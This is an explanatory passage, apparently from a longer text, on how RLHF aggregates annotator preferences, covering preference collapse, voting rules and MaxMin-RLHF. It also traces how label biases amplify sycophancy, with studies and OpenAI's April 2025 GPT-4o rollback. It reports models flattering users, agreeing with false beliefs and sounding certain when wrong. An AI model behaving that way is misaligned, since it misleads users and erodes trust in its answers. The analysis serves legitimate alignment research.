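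Their main example is an assistant that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The table uses invented values to extend the example to three kinds of advice.

| Advice | Value to the 80% with high incomes | Value to the 20% with low incomes | Average value | Average win rate |
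|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 90% |
| Campus visits | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 40% |
| Pell Grant | 1 | 20 | 4.8 | 20% |

The grant has the highest average value but gets the lowest reward. Raising its value to the low-income students to 200 would not increase its reward, because a comparison records which option someone prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always rank options correctly by average value using only such comparisons.

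Borda count also differs from majority rule. Suppose annotators see a third response, a refusal to discuss the car ban. Sixty per cent rank the recommendation first, the survey second and the refusal last. The other 40% rank the survey first, the refusal second and the recommendation last. The recommendation wins 60% of its comparisons. The survey wins 40% against the recommendation and 100% against the refusal, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores the survey highest, although most annotators prefer the recommendation. The result depends partly on which other responses annotators see.

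Annotators can also exploit the rule. If the 60% falsely ranked the refusal above the survey, the survey's average would fall to 40% and the recommendation would have the highest average.

Pooling does less harm when hidden differences behave like ordinary noise, shifting the value of each option independently and in the same pattern. The reward model's ranking then matches the average values. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because one group cares about one option far more than anyone else does. Asking annotators for numerical ratings would capture some of that intensity, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Ratings can also be unstable, as the PRISM data showed.

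### Counting the majority twice

Now suppose that 60% of the demonstrations also recommend an option. The ideal SFT policy then recommends one 60% of the time. With a reward gap of ln 1.5, the odds rule gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{recommend})}{\pi^*(\text{survey})}=\frac{0.6}{0.4}\times e^{(\ln 1.5)/\beta}=1.5^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

The 1 in the exponent comes from the demonstrations and the 1/β from the comparisons, so the same majority counts twice. The table shows the final percentage of recommendations for three SFT policies, all trained against the same reward.

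| β | SFT policy recommends 40% of the time | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 69.2 |
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 69.2 | 77.1 |
| 0.2 | 83.5 | 88.4 | 91.9 |
| 0.1 | 97.5 | 98.3 | 98.9 |

At a β of 1, the double count raises the share from 60% to 69.2%. At 0.1, it adds only 0.6 points, because the comparisons alone already eliminate almost all answers that survey the views. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the ideal policy would give such an answer about once in a billion times.

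This calculation assumes that a response's score depends only on whether it is a recommendation or a survey, although in practice a well-written survey may beat a clumsy recommendation. It also assumes that the reward model has learned the win rate exactly and that PPO has reached its optimum, which real runs seldom do. Finally, it assumes that annotators split between recommendations and surveys in the same proportions when they write demonstrations as when they compare responses. Annotators might instead write recommendations because they are quicker, but prefer to read surveys.

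In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) concluded from the odds rule that the policy can misrepresent people's preferences even if the reward model captures them perfectly. The policy is guaranteed to match those preferences only if β is 1 and the reference policy gives both responses the same probability. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, minority preferences practically vanish.

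Xiao and colleagues also looked for the conditions that produce this effect in Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, an older model from Meta. They sampled two responses to each prompt. The reference policy usually gave one a much higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is part of the reason, since each extra token lowers a response's probability.

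That limits what the experiment can show about viewpoints. A thousand differently worded surveys could each be less likely than one short recommendation but together make up most of the policy's answers. The unequal probabilities show that the reference policy strongly favours particular wordings, which it could do without favouring one side.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward, and describes strong KL penalties as a common way to limit it. The table is consistent with this explanation at a small β, where the reward dominates. Near a β of 1, the reference policy matters about as much as the reward.

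### Whose opinions tuned models express

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the US public. They measured the probability each model gave to each answer on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys, and scored how closely these probabilities matched the answers of 60 demographic groups. A score of 1 meant a perfect match, and answers next to each other on a scale counted as closer than answers at opposite ends.

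The base models' answers were closest to those of people who were moderate, had lower incomes, and were Protestant or Roman Catholic. The answers of OpenAI's tuned models were closer to those of people who were liberal, well educated and wealthy. The table compares davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
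|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The tuned model matched even liberals less well than the base model did, because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, whereas people in any group differ among themselves. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. When the researchers compared it with each group's most common answers instead, its answers were close to those of liberals and moderates.

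Preference collapse would produce this pattern, but the study can't show that pooled labels caused it. The two models differed in more than their human feedback, and OpenAI had not published who labelled the data for its commercial models. The tuned models' leanings do broadly match the demographics of the InstructGPT annotators, who were mostly young and educated, and people over 65 were among the groups that every model represented poorly. Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the models reflect their annotators' opinions.

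*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), a later study covering more countries, finds that models tend to match opinion in countries such as the United States, Canada and Chile better than in Myanmar or Egypt. It uses a different test, which asks models to state how opinions are distributed. A model could describe a divided public accurately and still give every user the same opinion.

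### Experiments with divided labels

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) set the level of disagreement themselves. They used questions about everyday decisions in which opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, favour different answers. For each of six such pairs of values, they trained reward models with labels that favoured one side on 100%, 75% or 55% of the questions. They then trained Llama 3.1 against each reward model and counted the new questions on which it gave a higher probability to the majority side's answer. They trained separate models towards each side and averaged the results, so an untrained model would score 50%. The table gives the averages as percentages.

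| Split of the labels | β = 0.2 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 0 | 52 | 92 |
| 75 to 25 | 58 | 93 |
| 55 to 45 | 47 | 70 |

With a weak penalty, a 25% minority made no visible difference. The reward models trained on 75/25 labels scored the majority's side higher on nearly every question, including those where the label favored the minority's side. Like most InstructGPT comparisons, each question had only one label, so the reward model could learn the majority's general preference, but the labels didn't show that any particular question was contested.

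The median gaps ranged from 0.03 to 0.26, well below the ln 3 (about 1.10) that the ideal calculation gives for a 75/25 split. This may be because each reward model had received only six or seven updates. A very small β can still greatly amplify gaps of this size.

These percentages are also only a rough measure of collapse. A model would score 100% whether it gave the majority's answer a probability of 60% or 99.9% on every question. In most runs, the trained models put less than 40% of their probability on the two answer letters. Their free-text answers support the main trend for unanimous labels, where a lower β moved the answers further towards the rewarded side.

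A model's answers can lose variety before training uses any reward. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed several versions of Olmo 3 through their training stages. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage across 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

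| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | – | 93 |

The Think version lost most of its diversity during SFT, when it imitated two teacher models. This is consistent with the idea that SFT matches the distribution of its demonstrations, because two teachers produce a narrower range of answers than the web does. On prompts from PRISM, many of which concern contested values, the Think version lost 78% of its diversity.

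Some of the lost variety was worth losing, because a base model gives many wrong or irrelevant answers and removing them makes the rest more alike. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one programming test, compared with 83% on a test of following exact instructions. The reinforcement learning also used checked answers, so its small effect is weak evidence about rewards learned from people who disagree.

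### When several answers are acceptable

Annotators comparing two answers must pick a winner even if they would accept both. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge each answer separately. One of their examples is the date of independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, with Sabah and Sarawak, formed in 1963, so either year can be a reasonable answer.

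Three participants judged three model-written answers to each of 107 prompts. On 85 prompts (79%), a majority supported at least two of the answers. Choosing only the most popular answer would discard the others that a majority supported. Answers in one of the three positions had majority support on 73 prompts but won only 14.

The 79% is weak evidence because participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and accepting that share at random would have given about 80% of prompts two answers with majority support. The written reasons are better evidence. On a question about using Malay in a private company, for instance, participants accepted both practical advice and an answer about the tension between national identity and office norms.

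Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, and a reward model does not simply discard the runner-up. It gives two answers equal scores if they win equally often. The runner-up is lost later, when training with a small β magnifies any gap between the scores. The criticism by Chua and colleagues applies more directly to how developers collect labels. For example, Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties from the reward model's training data, which removed direct evidence that both responses were acceptable.

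### The case for a single policy

Some disagreement is error. If 40% of annotators prefer an answer with a wrong date because they didn't check it, the policy shouldn't give the wrong date 40% of the time. A developer may also have good reason to overrule a minority that prefers answers containing dangerous instructions or insults. The held-out annotators' preference for InstructGPT suggests that pooling also works well for ordinary requests.

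Reproducing a split at random also satisfies fewer users than always following the majority. Suppose 60% of users want a recommendation about the car ban and 40% want a survey. A policy that always recommends suits 60% of them. A policy that recommends 60% of the time, without knowing who is asking, suits 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. Someone who asked twice would get different styles 48% of the time. The mixed policy is better for the minority, who get what they want in 40% of answers instead of none.

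The best defence of a single policy is therefore that it gives users a default they can change by asking. This defence holds only if the model can still follow such requests. Dierking and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on one side's answers alone. Before fine-tuning, the model could follow instructions to answer from either side on 88% of multiple-choice questions, and afterwards it could do so on 0.9%.

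The loss was much smaller when the model answered in its own words. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral and 7 fully expresses the requested view, the average score for requests for the opposing side fell from 6.28 to 5.12. Brief training on which answer fits which view raised the multiple-choice figure to 95%, while the model kept its default on 90% of questions. A developer can apparently give a model a firm default and still have it adapt on request, at least for views that users can state plainly. But many users won't state them, and the low-income student may not know that the Pell Grant exists.

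### Scoring the spread of opinion

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed replacing each response's single score with a distribution of scores. One version learns the distribution's average and spread, and another learns the probability of each of several possible scores. Training makes the observed choices as likely as possible under these distributions.

Developers need many comparisons to see how widely annotators' opinions of an answer are spread. An answer that half the annotators love and half hate wins about half its comparisons against almost any other answer, while one that everyone finds mediocre beats the bad answers and loses to the good ones. A developer still can't tell from the spread why the labels vary, because both momentary errors and lasting disagreement can widen it.

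They tested the method on HH-RLHF, where annotators had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward models had no input indicating which standard applied. Using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, they counted how often a reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one.

| Reward model | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
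|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, ranked by its average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, ranked by its lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking responses by the bottom of the distribution, which penalises any response that some annotators would score very low. The study did not use these scores to train a policy. Such a ranking almost gives those annotators a veto, so it would favour bland answers on contested subjects. It wouldn't help the low-income students either, because it would rank the essay tips, whose lowest value is 3, above the grant, whose lowest value is 1.

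### Protecting the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses a separate reward for each group of annotators and trains the policy to raise the average reward of whichever group does worst:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r_g(x,y)\right].$$

Here $r_g$ is the reward for group $g$, and a KL penalty usually applies as well. In the car-ban example, suppose each group gains one point from its favoured style and nothing from the other. Without the penalty, the best policy recommends half the time. This holds even if the groups split 99 to 1, so a very small group can have as much influence as everyone else combined. If a third style, perhaps a survey that ends with a tentative recommendation, gave both groups 0.7 points, the policy would always use it.

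A less obvious problem is that the method compares scores between groups, but preference labels don't supply a common zero point. With the values in the Pell Grant table, the high-income group is worse off whenever the assistant mentions the grant, so the best policy gives only essay tips. If zero is instead set at each group's score for its favourite advice, the low-income group loses 17 points from essay tips and the high-income group loses 2 from the grant. The best policy then mentions the grant 89% of the time. The developer's choice of zero can therefore change the best policy even when the annotators' preferences stay the same.

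The developer also has to know who belongs to which group, or infer it from patterns in the labels. Chakraborty and colleagues reported gains for minority groups in experiments with GPT-2 and a larger language model, but a sensible result depends on finding the groups that matter.

### Voting rules

Pooling comparisons already amounts to a vote by Borda count, so a developer could deliberately choose a different voting rule. A developer who does so openly can at least explain and defend the choice. In 2024 Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that social choice theory, which studies such rules, should guide how developers combine feedback. In the refusal example, majority rule would favour the recommendation, while Borda count would favour the survey.

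The argument is mainly theoretical. It is hard to apply because annotators need to vote on the same options, and InstructGPT usually had only one annotator per prompt. A developer would have to pay several people to rank every set of responses, or train a model to predict how other annotators would have voted. Changing the voting rule also doesn't remove the incentive to vote dishonestly. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every rule that picks one winner from three or more possible winners can be manipulated, unless it relies on chance or gives one voter all the power.

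A rule that picks one winner also leaves the minority without its preferred answer. Chua and colleagues make a similar point about methods that model diverse preferences but still select one response per prompt.

### Group and personal models

A reward model could take the user's group, or the individual user, as part of its input. The policy could then recommend an option to users who want a recommendation and survey the views for the rest, and in the idealised example everyone would get the style they prefer. This addresses the cause that Siththaranjan and colleagues identified, because the reward model's input now includes the context that was hidden.

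Preserving disagreement among annotators requires far more detailed data. Group distributional preference optimisation, a 2025 method by Binwei Yao and colleagues, trains a model to choose a belief and then write a response that fits it. The training matches the model's beliefs to their actual distribution in the group and applies a form of DPO within each belief. According to Dierking and colleagues, this needs responses labelled by belief, which Yao and colleagues acknowledge many real preference datasets lack. Personal models need enough labels from each person to distinguish lasting preferences from momentary ones, and they have to store that information.

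Prompting takes fewer resources. Santurkar and colleagues asked models to answer as members of 22 groups. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to the group's, but the models that had favoured some groups over others still did. In the 2025 study of global opinion, prompting models in a country's language brought their answers closer to its people's opinions in more than 82% of 240 cases. Santurkar and colleagues warn that closer matching could reinforce polarisation, since users would hear more of what they already believe.

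### Matching a chosen mix

A developer can also keep the reward and change the training objective. Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the policy maximises the average of $r(x,y)-\log\pi(y\mid x)$. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r}$. With one response of each style and a reward gap of $\ln 1.5$, it recommends 60% of the time, whatever the SFT policy did.

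Used directly, this objective produced unreadable text, because there are so many possible responses that the nonsensical ones together received too much probability. The researchers therefore applied the new term only to responses that were reasonably likely under the reference policy, and kept a KL penalty for the others. This version reduced the mismatch between policy and reward by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

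Matching individual responses doesn't guarantee the right mix of viewpoints. If the policy could word the survey in three equally good ways and the recommendation in only one, the odds of giving the recommendation rather than the survey would be 1.5 to 3, so it would recommend a third of the time.

Dierking and colleagues avoid this problem by setting a target for the viewpoints themselves. They keep the usual reward and KL penalty, then add a second penalty, with weight γ, for departing from a mix that the developer has chosen. If $p_{\text{RLHF}}$ is the mix that ordinary training would produce and $q$ is the target, the best mix satisfies

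$$p(s)\propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\gamma}{\beta+\gamma},$$

where $s$ is a viewpoint. With β at 0.1 and a 60/40 target, a γ of 0.9 brings the share of recommendations down from 98.9% to 69.2%. Among answers that share a viewpoint, the policy still favours the same ones as before.

In two preliminary tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method moved answers on one pair of values closer to the target while the reward pushed answers on another pair toward one side. The method relies on language models to judge which prompts involve the values and where each answer falls between them. It also measures the mix across all relevant prompts, so a model could meet a 60/40 target by always giving a recommendation on 60% of the questions and never on the rest. Someone still has to choose the target.

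### The mixture left by SFT

Most of these repairs change the reward and leave the demonstrations alone. If a repaired reward model scores recommendations and surveys equally, the odds rule keeps the SFT policy's 60/40 split at any β. If one prolific annotator caused that split, as in the earlier example, the policy keeps that person's habit after the repair. A developer who knows about the imbalance could correct it by deliberately rewarding surveys more, but reweighting the demonstrations by author is simpler.

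When models write the demonstrations, the developer can use a wider range of teachers. The Instruct version of Olmo 3 started its SFT from the Think version, which had already lost most of its variety. Karouzos and colleagues found that after training on demonstrations from more sources, Instruct had regained a median of 40% of the lost variety. The new demonstrations also left out the long reasoning, but they found that suppressing the Think version's reasoning did not restore its variety, so the wider range of sources is the likelier cause.

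## How a systematic bias in labels grows during training

A bias that most annotators share doesn't show up as disagreement among them, and the reward model learns to score it as quality. Reinforcement learning can then make the biased behaviour much more common than it was in the SFT model. Sycophancy is the best-studied example.

### From labels to policy

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how a preference for responses that agree with the user passes through training. They use prompts such as one in which a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and says they think so but aren't sure. One response agrees, while another explains that muscle can shrink but cannot become fat.

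Suppose annotators choose the agreeing response 60% of the time, perhaps because it seems kinder or because they believe the myth themselves. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model learns to score agreement about 0.4 points higher. As before, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the KL coefficient, so their formulas have $\beta r$ where $r/\beta$ appears here.)

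Let $A$ be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The average of $A$ under the best policy is the average of $A\,e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference policy, divided by $Z$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$. Subtracting the starting average of $A$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A]=\frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(A,\;e^{r/\beta}\right)}{Z}=\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{Z}.$$

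Here $p$ is the starting share of agreeing responses, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among them, and $m_0$ is the same average among the correcting ones. Since $Z$ is positive, agreement increases exactly when it covaries positively with the exponentiated reward under the starting policy. This is the Price equation again, applied to a whole run instead of a single update.

In the muscle example, suppose every agreeing response scores 0.4, every correcting one scores 0, and β is 0.2. Then $m_1$ is $e^2$, or 7.39, and $m_0$ is 1. If the SFT model agrees 30% of the time, $Z$ is 2.92 and agreement rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 6.39 / 2.92, or 0.46. This takes it from 30% to 76%, although annotators preferred the agreeing response only 60% of the time.

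Best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and returns the one with the highest reward, can amplify the same bias without further training. If every agreeing response outscores every correcting one, the best of four agrees with the user in $1-0.7^4$ of cases, which is also 76%. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the responses, so a reward gap of 0.001 would produce the same result, whereas under the KL penalty a gap that small would change almost nothing at this β.

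### What the SFT model contributes

The same reward has very different effects on different SFT models. The table gives the final percentage of agreeing responses when agreement scores 0.4 points higher.

| Agreement after SFT | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48.8 | 76.0 | 95.9 |
| 10% | 19.8 | 45.1 | 85.8 |
| 1% | 2.2 | 6.9 | 35.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 5.2 |

At a β of 0.2, an SFT model that agrees with a false belief 1% of the time ends up doing so only 6.9% of the time. SFT therefore determines how much bias there is to amplify. Shapira and colleagues point out that amplification is negligible when the starting policy gives nearly the same answer whatever the user believes, because $p(1-p)$ is close to zero. Demonstrations that correct mistaken users could partly prevent amplification even if the reward stays biased.

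The protection from a low starting rate weakens quickly as β falls. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the ideal policy would almost always agree, even if the model started out agreeing only 0.1% of the time. The low starting rate would then help only if PPO sampled too few agreeing responses to reinforce.

### When most annotators prefer agreement

Even if annotators prefer agreement in most comparisons, training won't necessarily make the policy more sycophantic. With a strong KL penalty, sycophancy increases if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones, and decreases if they have a lower one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between those averages equals the log-odds that the agreeing response is preferred, averaged over pairs with one response of each kind. A few pairs in which agreement is very likely to lose can therefore outweigh many in which it is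 slightly favored.

Suppose 90% of the agreeing responses are harmless and beat a correction 60% of the time. The other 10% also encourage something dangerous and win 1% of the time. Agreeing responses win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, compared with zero for the corrections.

Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist however large the majority for agreement is. In the example, though, agreement falls only if β is above about 10, which is higher than the values developers use. At a β of 0.2, the dangerous responses almost disappear while the harmless ones still score higher than the corrections, and agreement rises from 30% to 75%.

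A small β can also reduce agreement if a few corrections score very highly. Suppose agreeing responses score 0.4, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the remaining 5% score 3.4. Agreement wins 57% of comparisons and has the higher average reward, so weak optimisation (a large β) increases it. At a β of 0.2, agreement almost vanishes in favour of the high-scoring corrections, provided training samples enough of those corrections. The average label is therefore a poor guide to the effect of strong optimisation, because that effect depends on the highest-scoring responses.

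The reward model may also fail to fit the annotators' choices. Shapira and colleagues construct four responses whose labels favour agreement by an average of 0.32 in log-odds, yet the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives agreement a reward 0.07 lower. Their bound rules this out under certain conditions. For example, if all the true and predicted win rates for the response pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, agreement must get a higher average reward whenever the labels favour it by an average of more than 0.22 in log-odds.

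### Traits that nobody prefers

The same covariance that reduced the disclaimers in the earlier example can also spread a trait that the reward ignores. Suppose half of an SFT model's answers are thorough and score 1, and half are thin and score 0. A stock opening such as "Great question!" appears in 30% of the thorough answers and 10% of the thin ones, or 20% overall. At a β of 0.2, more than 99% of the ideal policy's answers are thorough, so the phrase appears in about 30% of its answers, although no annotator wanted it.

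The phrase's share stops growing at 30% as long as the reward model gives no points for the phrase, because thorough answers then score the same with or without it. But in the responses that annotators compared, the phrase was also more common in better answers, so the reward model may have learned to score it as a sign of quality. If the phrase earns even 0.4 points, its share rises to 76%.

Agreement with users can spread in the same way, since a good answer often agrees with a user who is right. Soubki and colleagues trained arithmetic models with hints that were usually right, and the models learned to follow wrong hints too, even though the reward checked only the answer.

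### Measuring the tilt in reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real rewards favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions from existing benchmarks and added a sign of what the user believed. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged the model's earlier answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 responses, telling the model to support the user in half of them and to put factual accuracy first in the other half. They then scored the responses with three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons.

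Responses that agreed with the user had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The rate was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The reward favoured correcting the user on most prompts, so the bias towards agreement affects a large minority of questions rather than being a general preference for flattery.

The measurement probably includes some differences in style. When instructed to agree, the model was also told not to acknowledge any doubt, and Shapira and colleagues did not match the two sets for length or tone. A reward model that gives higher scores to confident, encouraging text could favour the agreeing set for that reason alone. Some of the prompts also contain no false belief, such as a question about the model's favourite colour that suggests blue.

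The researchers next tested whether the tilt predicts how behaviour changes. They split the prompts by whether the average reward favoured agreement or correction, then applied best-of-N sampling to an SFT model that had not written the original responses. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts tilted towards agreement and fell on the others. The tilt measured on artificial responses therefore carries over to ordinary samples. This is a mild test, however, because the same reward model measured the tilt and chose the responses.

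The evidence about PPO is weaker. A checkpoint trained with PPO from the same SFT model was more sycophantic than that model, but Shapira and colleagues report this only for all prompts combined, so the result can't show whether PPO increased agreement on the tilted prompts and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts.

### What human preference data reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the bias in the labels themselves. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and matching the user's beliefs. A statistical model using only these features predicted the annotators' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

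Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which response won, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also raised a response's chances. All else equal, no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. But even a 56% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, which at a β of 0.2 would raise a behaviour's frequency from 30% to 59%.

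Optimisation had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 more often praised work that users said they liked and more often repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. When Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model for best-of-N sampling from an earlier model, it repeated such mistakes less often and gave fewer answers that conformed to users' beliefs. The covariance result allows for this difference, because the covariance's sign depends on the starting policy's responses as well as the reward. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and SFT had probably contributed.

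In a newer study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) question how much of the preference for agreement is a fault. They graded how strongly responses in three human preference datasets agreed with the user's claims, using a language model whose judgements of inappropriate agreement matched people's in about 92% of test cases. Figures in the table are percentages, and the last column leaves out pairs where both responses agreed equally with the user.

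| Dataset | More agreeable response preferred | No difference in agreement | Less agreeable response preferred | More agreeable response's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | 58.8 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | 58.9 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | 52.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for agreeable responses was weak and often largest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the more agreeable response's win rate exceeded its loss rate by about 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. They conclude that the data don't support the simple story that annotators teach models to flatter.

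The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin for the more agreeable response was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people using the site, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The people, prompts and instructions all differed, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences affected the margins.

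A weak preference in the labels can have a large effect on the policy. The 59% win rates in two of the datasets are almost the same as the 60% in the muscle example, where agreement rose from 30% to 76%. The comparison is rough, because most of the cases behind those win rates don't involve false beliefs, and the responses weren't matched on other qualities. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on many cases of justified agreement could learn to reward agreement in general, though they did not train one on the data to test this.

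### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

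Changing only the weights on two rewards can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the main reward scores correction 0.3 points higher than agreement, while user ratings score agreement 0.5 points higher. With 90% of the weight on the main reward, correction has a net advantage of 0.22, and at a β of 0.2 agreement falls from 30% to 12%. With equal weights, agreement has a net advantage of 0.10 and rises from 30% to 41%.

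OpenAI's checks before release mostly missed the problem. The model did well on automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reactions. Asking users whether they like a model is a poor test for this bias, because users tend to like sycophantic models.

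The account is useful evidence that user feedback can shift a widely used model. It doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up reward, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison with that reward removed.

### Length and word choice

Annotators' preference for long answers is a familiar problem in RLHF, but by 2026 some reward models had the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a wordier version of the correct answer. The wordier versions averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the shorter correct answers. A model without a length bias should prefer each correct version to the wrong answer equally often.

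An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, but it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was wordy. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that the curation overcorrected.

The reward models also penalised hedging. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. A policy trained against such a reward would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

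There is less evidence about individual words. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists exclamation marks (as in "Sure!"), bold type and extra paragraphs among the features that reward models can favour. Fein and colleagues tested more broadly whether rewards rise or fall as a response becomes more typical of a particular language model. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. A reward model may therefore favour one language model's habitual phrasing even though nobody asked annotators about it.

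### Biases that reward models inherit

As the dialect results suggested, a reward model may take some preferences from its base model instead of from the labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and compared the scores of possible answers.

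The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about agency, such as "success" and "capability", while the Gemma-based ones favoured words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". In an earlier study, two reward models from the same developer had been trained on the same preference data, but the Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest and the Gemma-based one scored variants of "Love" highest.

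To rule out other differences, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. With another dataset, reducing the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Qwen leaned even further towards communion, and their gap with the others hadn't closed after 100,000 pairs.

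The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to the words, even before instruction tuning. The annotators' labels were identical, so they can't explain why the reward models differ. However, the experiment doesn't show that either family departs from what annotators wanted. One-word answers are also weak evidence of how a reward model would judge a long response about freedom or friendship.

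The base model may also affect sycophancy. Three of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested came from the same training pipeline, Skywork, but had different base models. For each reward model, the researchers kept only the questions it got right when the user expressed no view, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The model built on Qwen3-8B sided with the user 24% of the time, the one on Llama-3.1-8B 31%, and the one on the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B 43%. Part of the gap may come from the questions, which differed somewhat between models. The DeBERTa model, which was trained differently, had the highest rate of the five, at 63%.

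If a developer builds both the policy and the reward model from the same base model, the base model's preferences can affect training twice, through the starting policy and through the reward, as the majority's preferences do in the car-ban example. Collecting labels from a more representative group of annotators would not directly correct either effect, although enough new labels could outweigh the preferences the reward model inherited.

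### Penalising agreement

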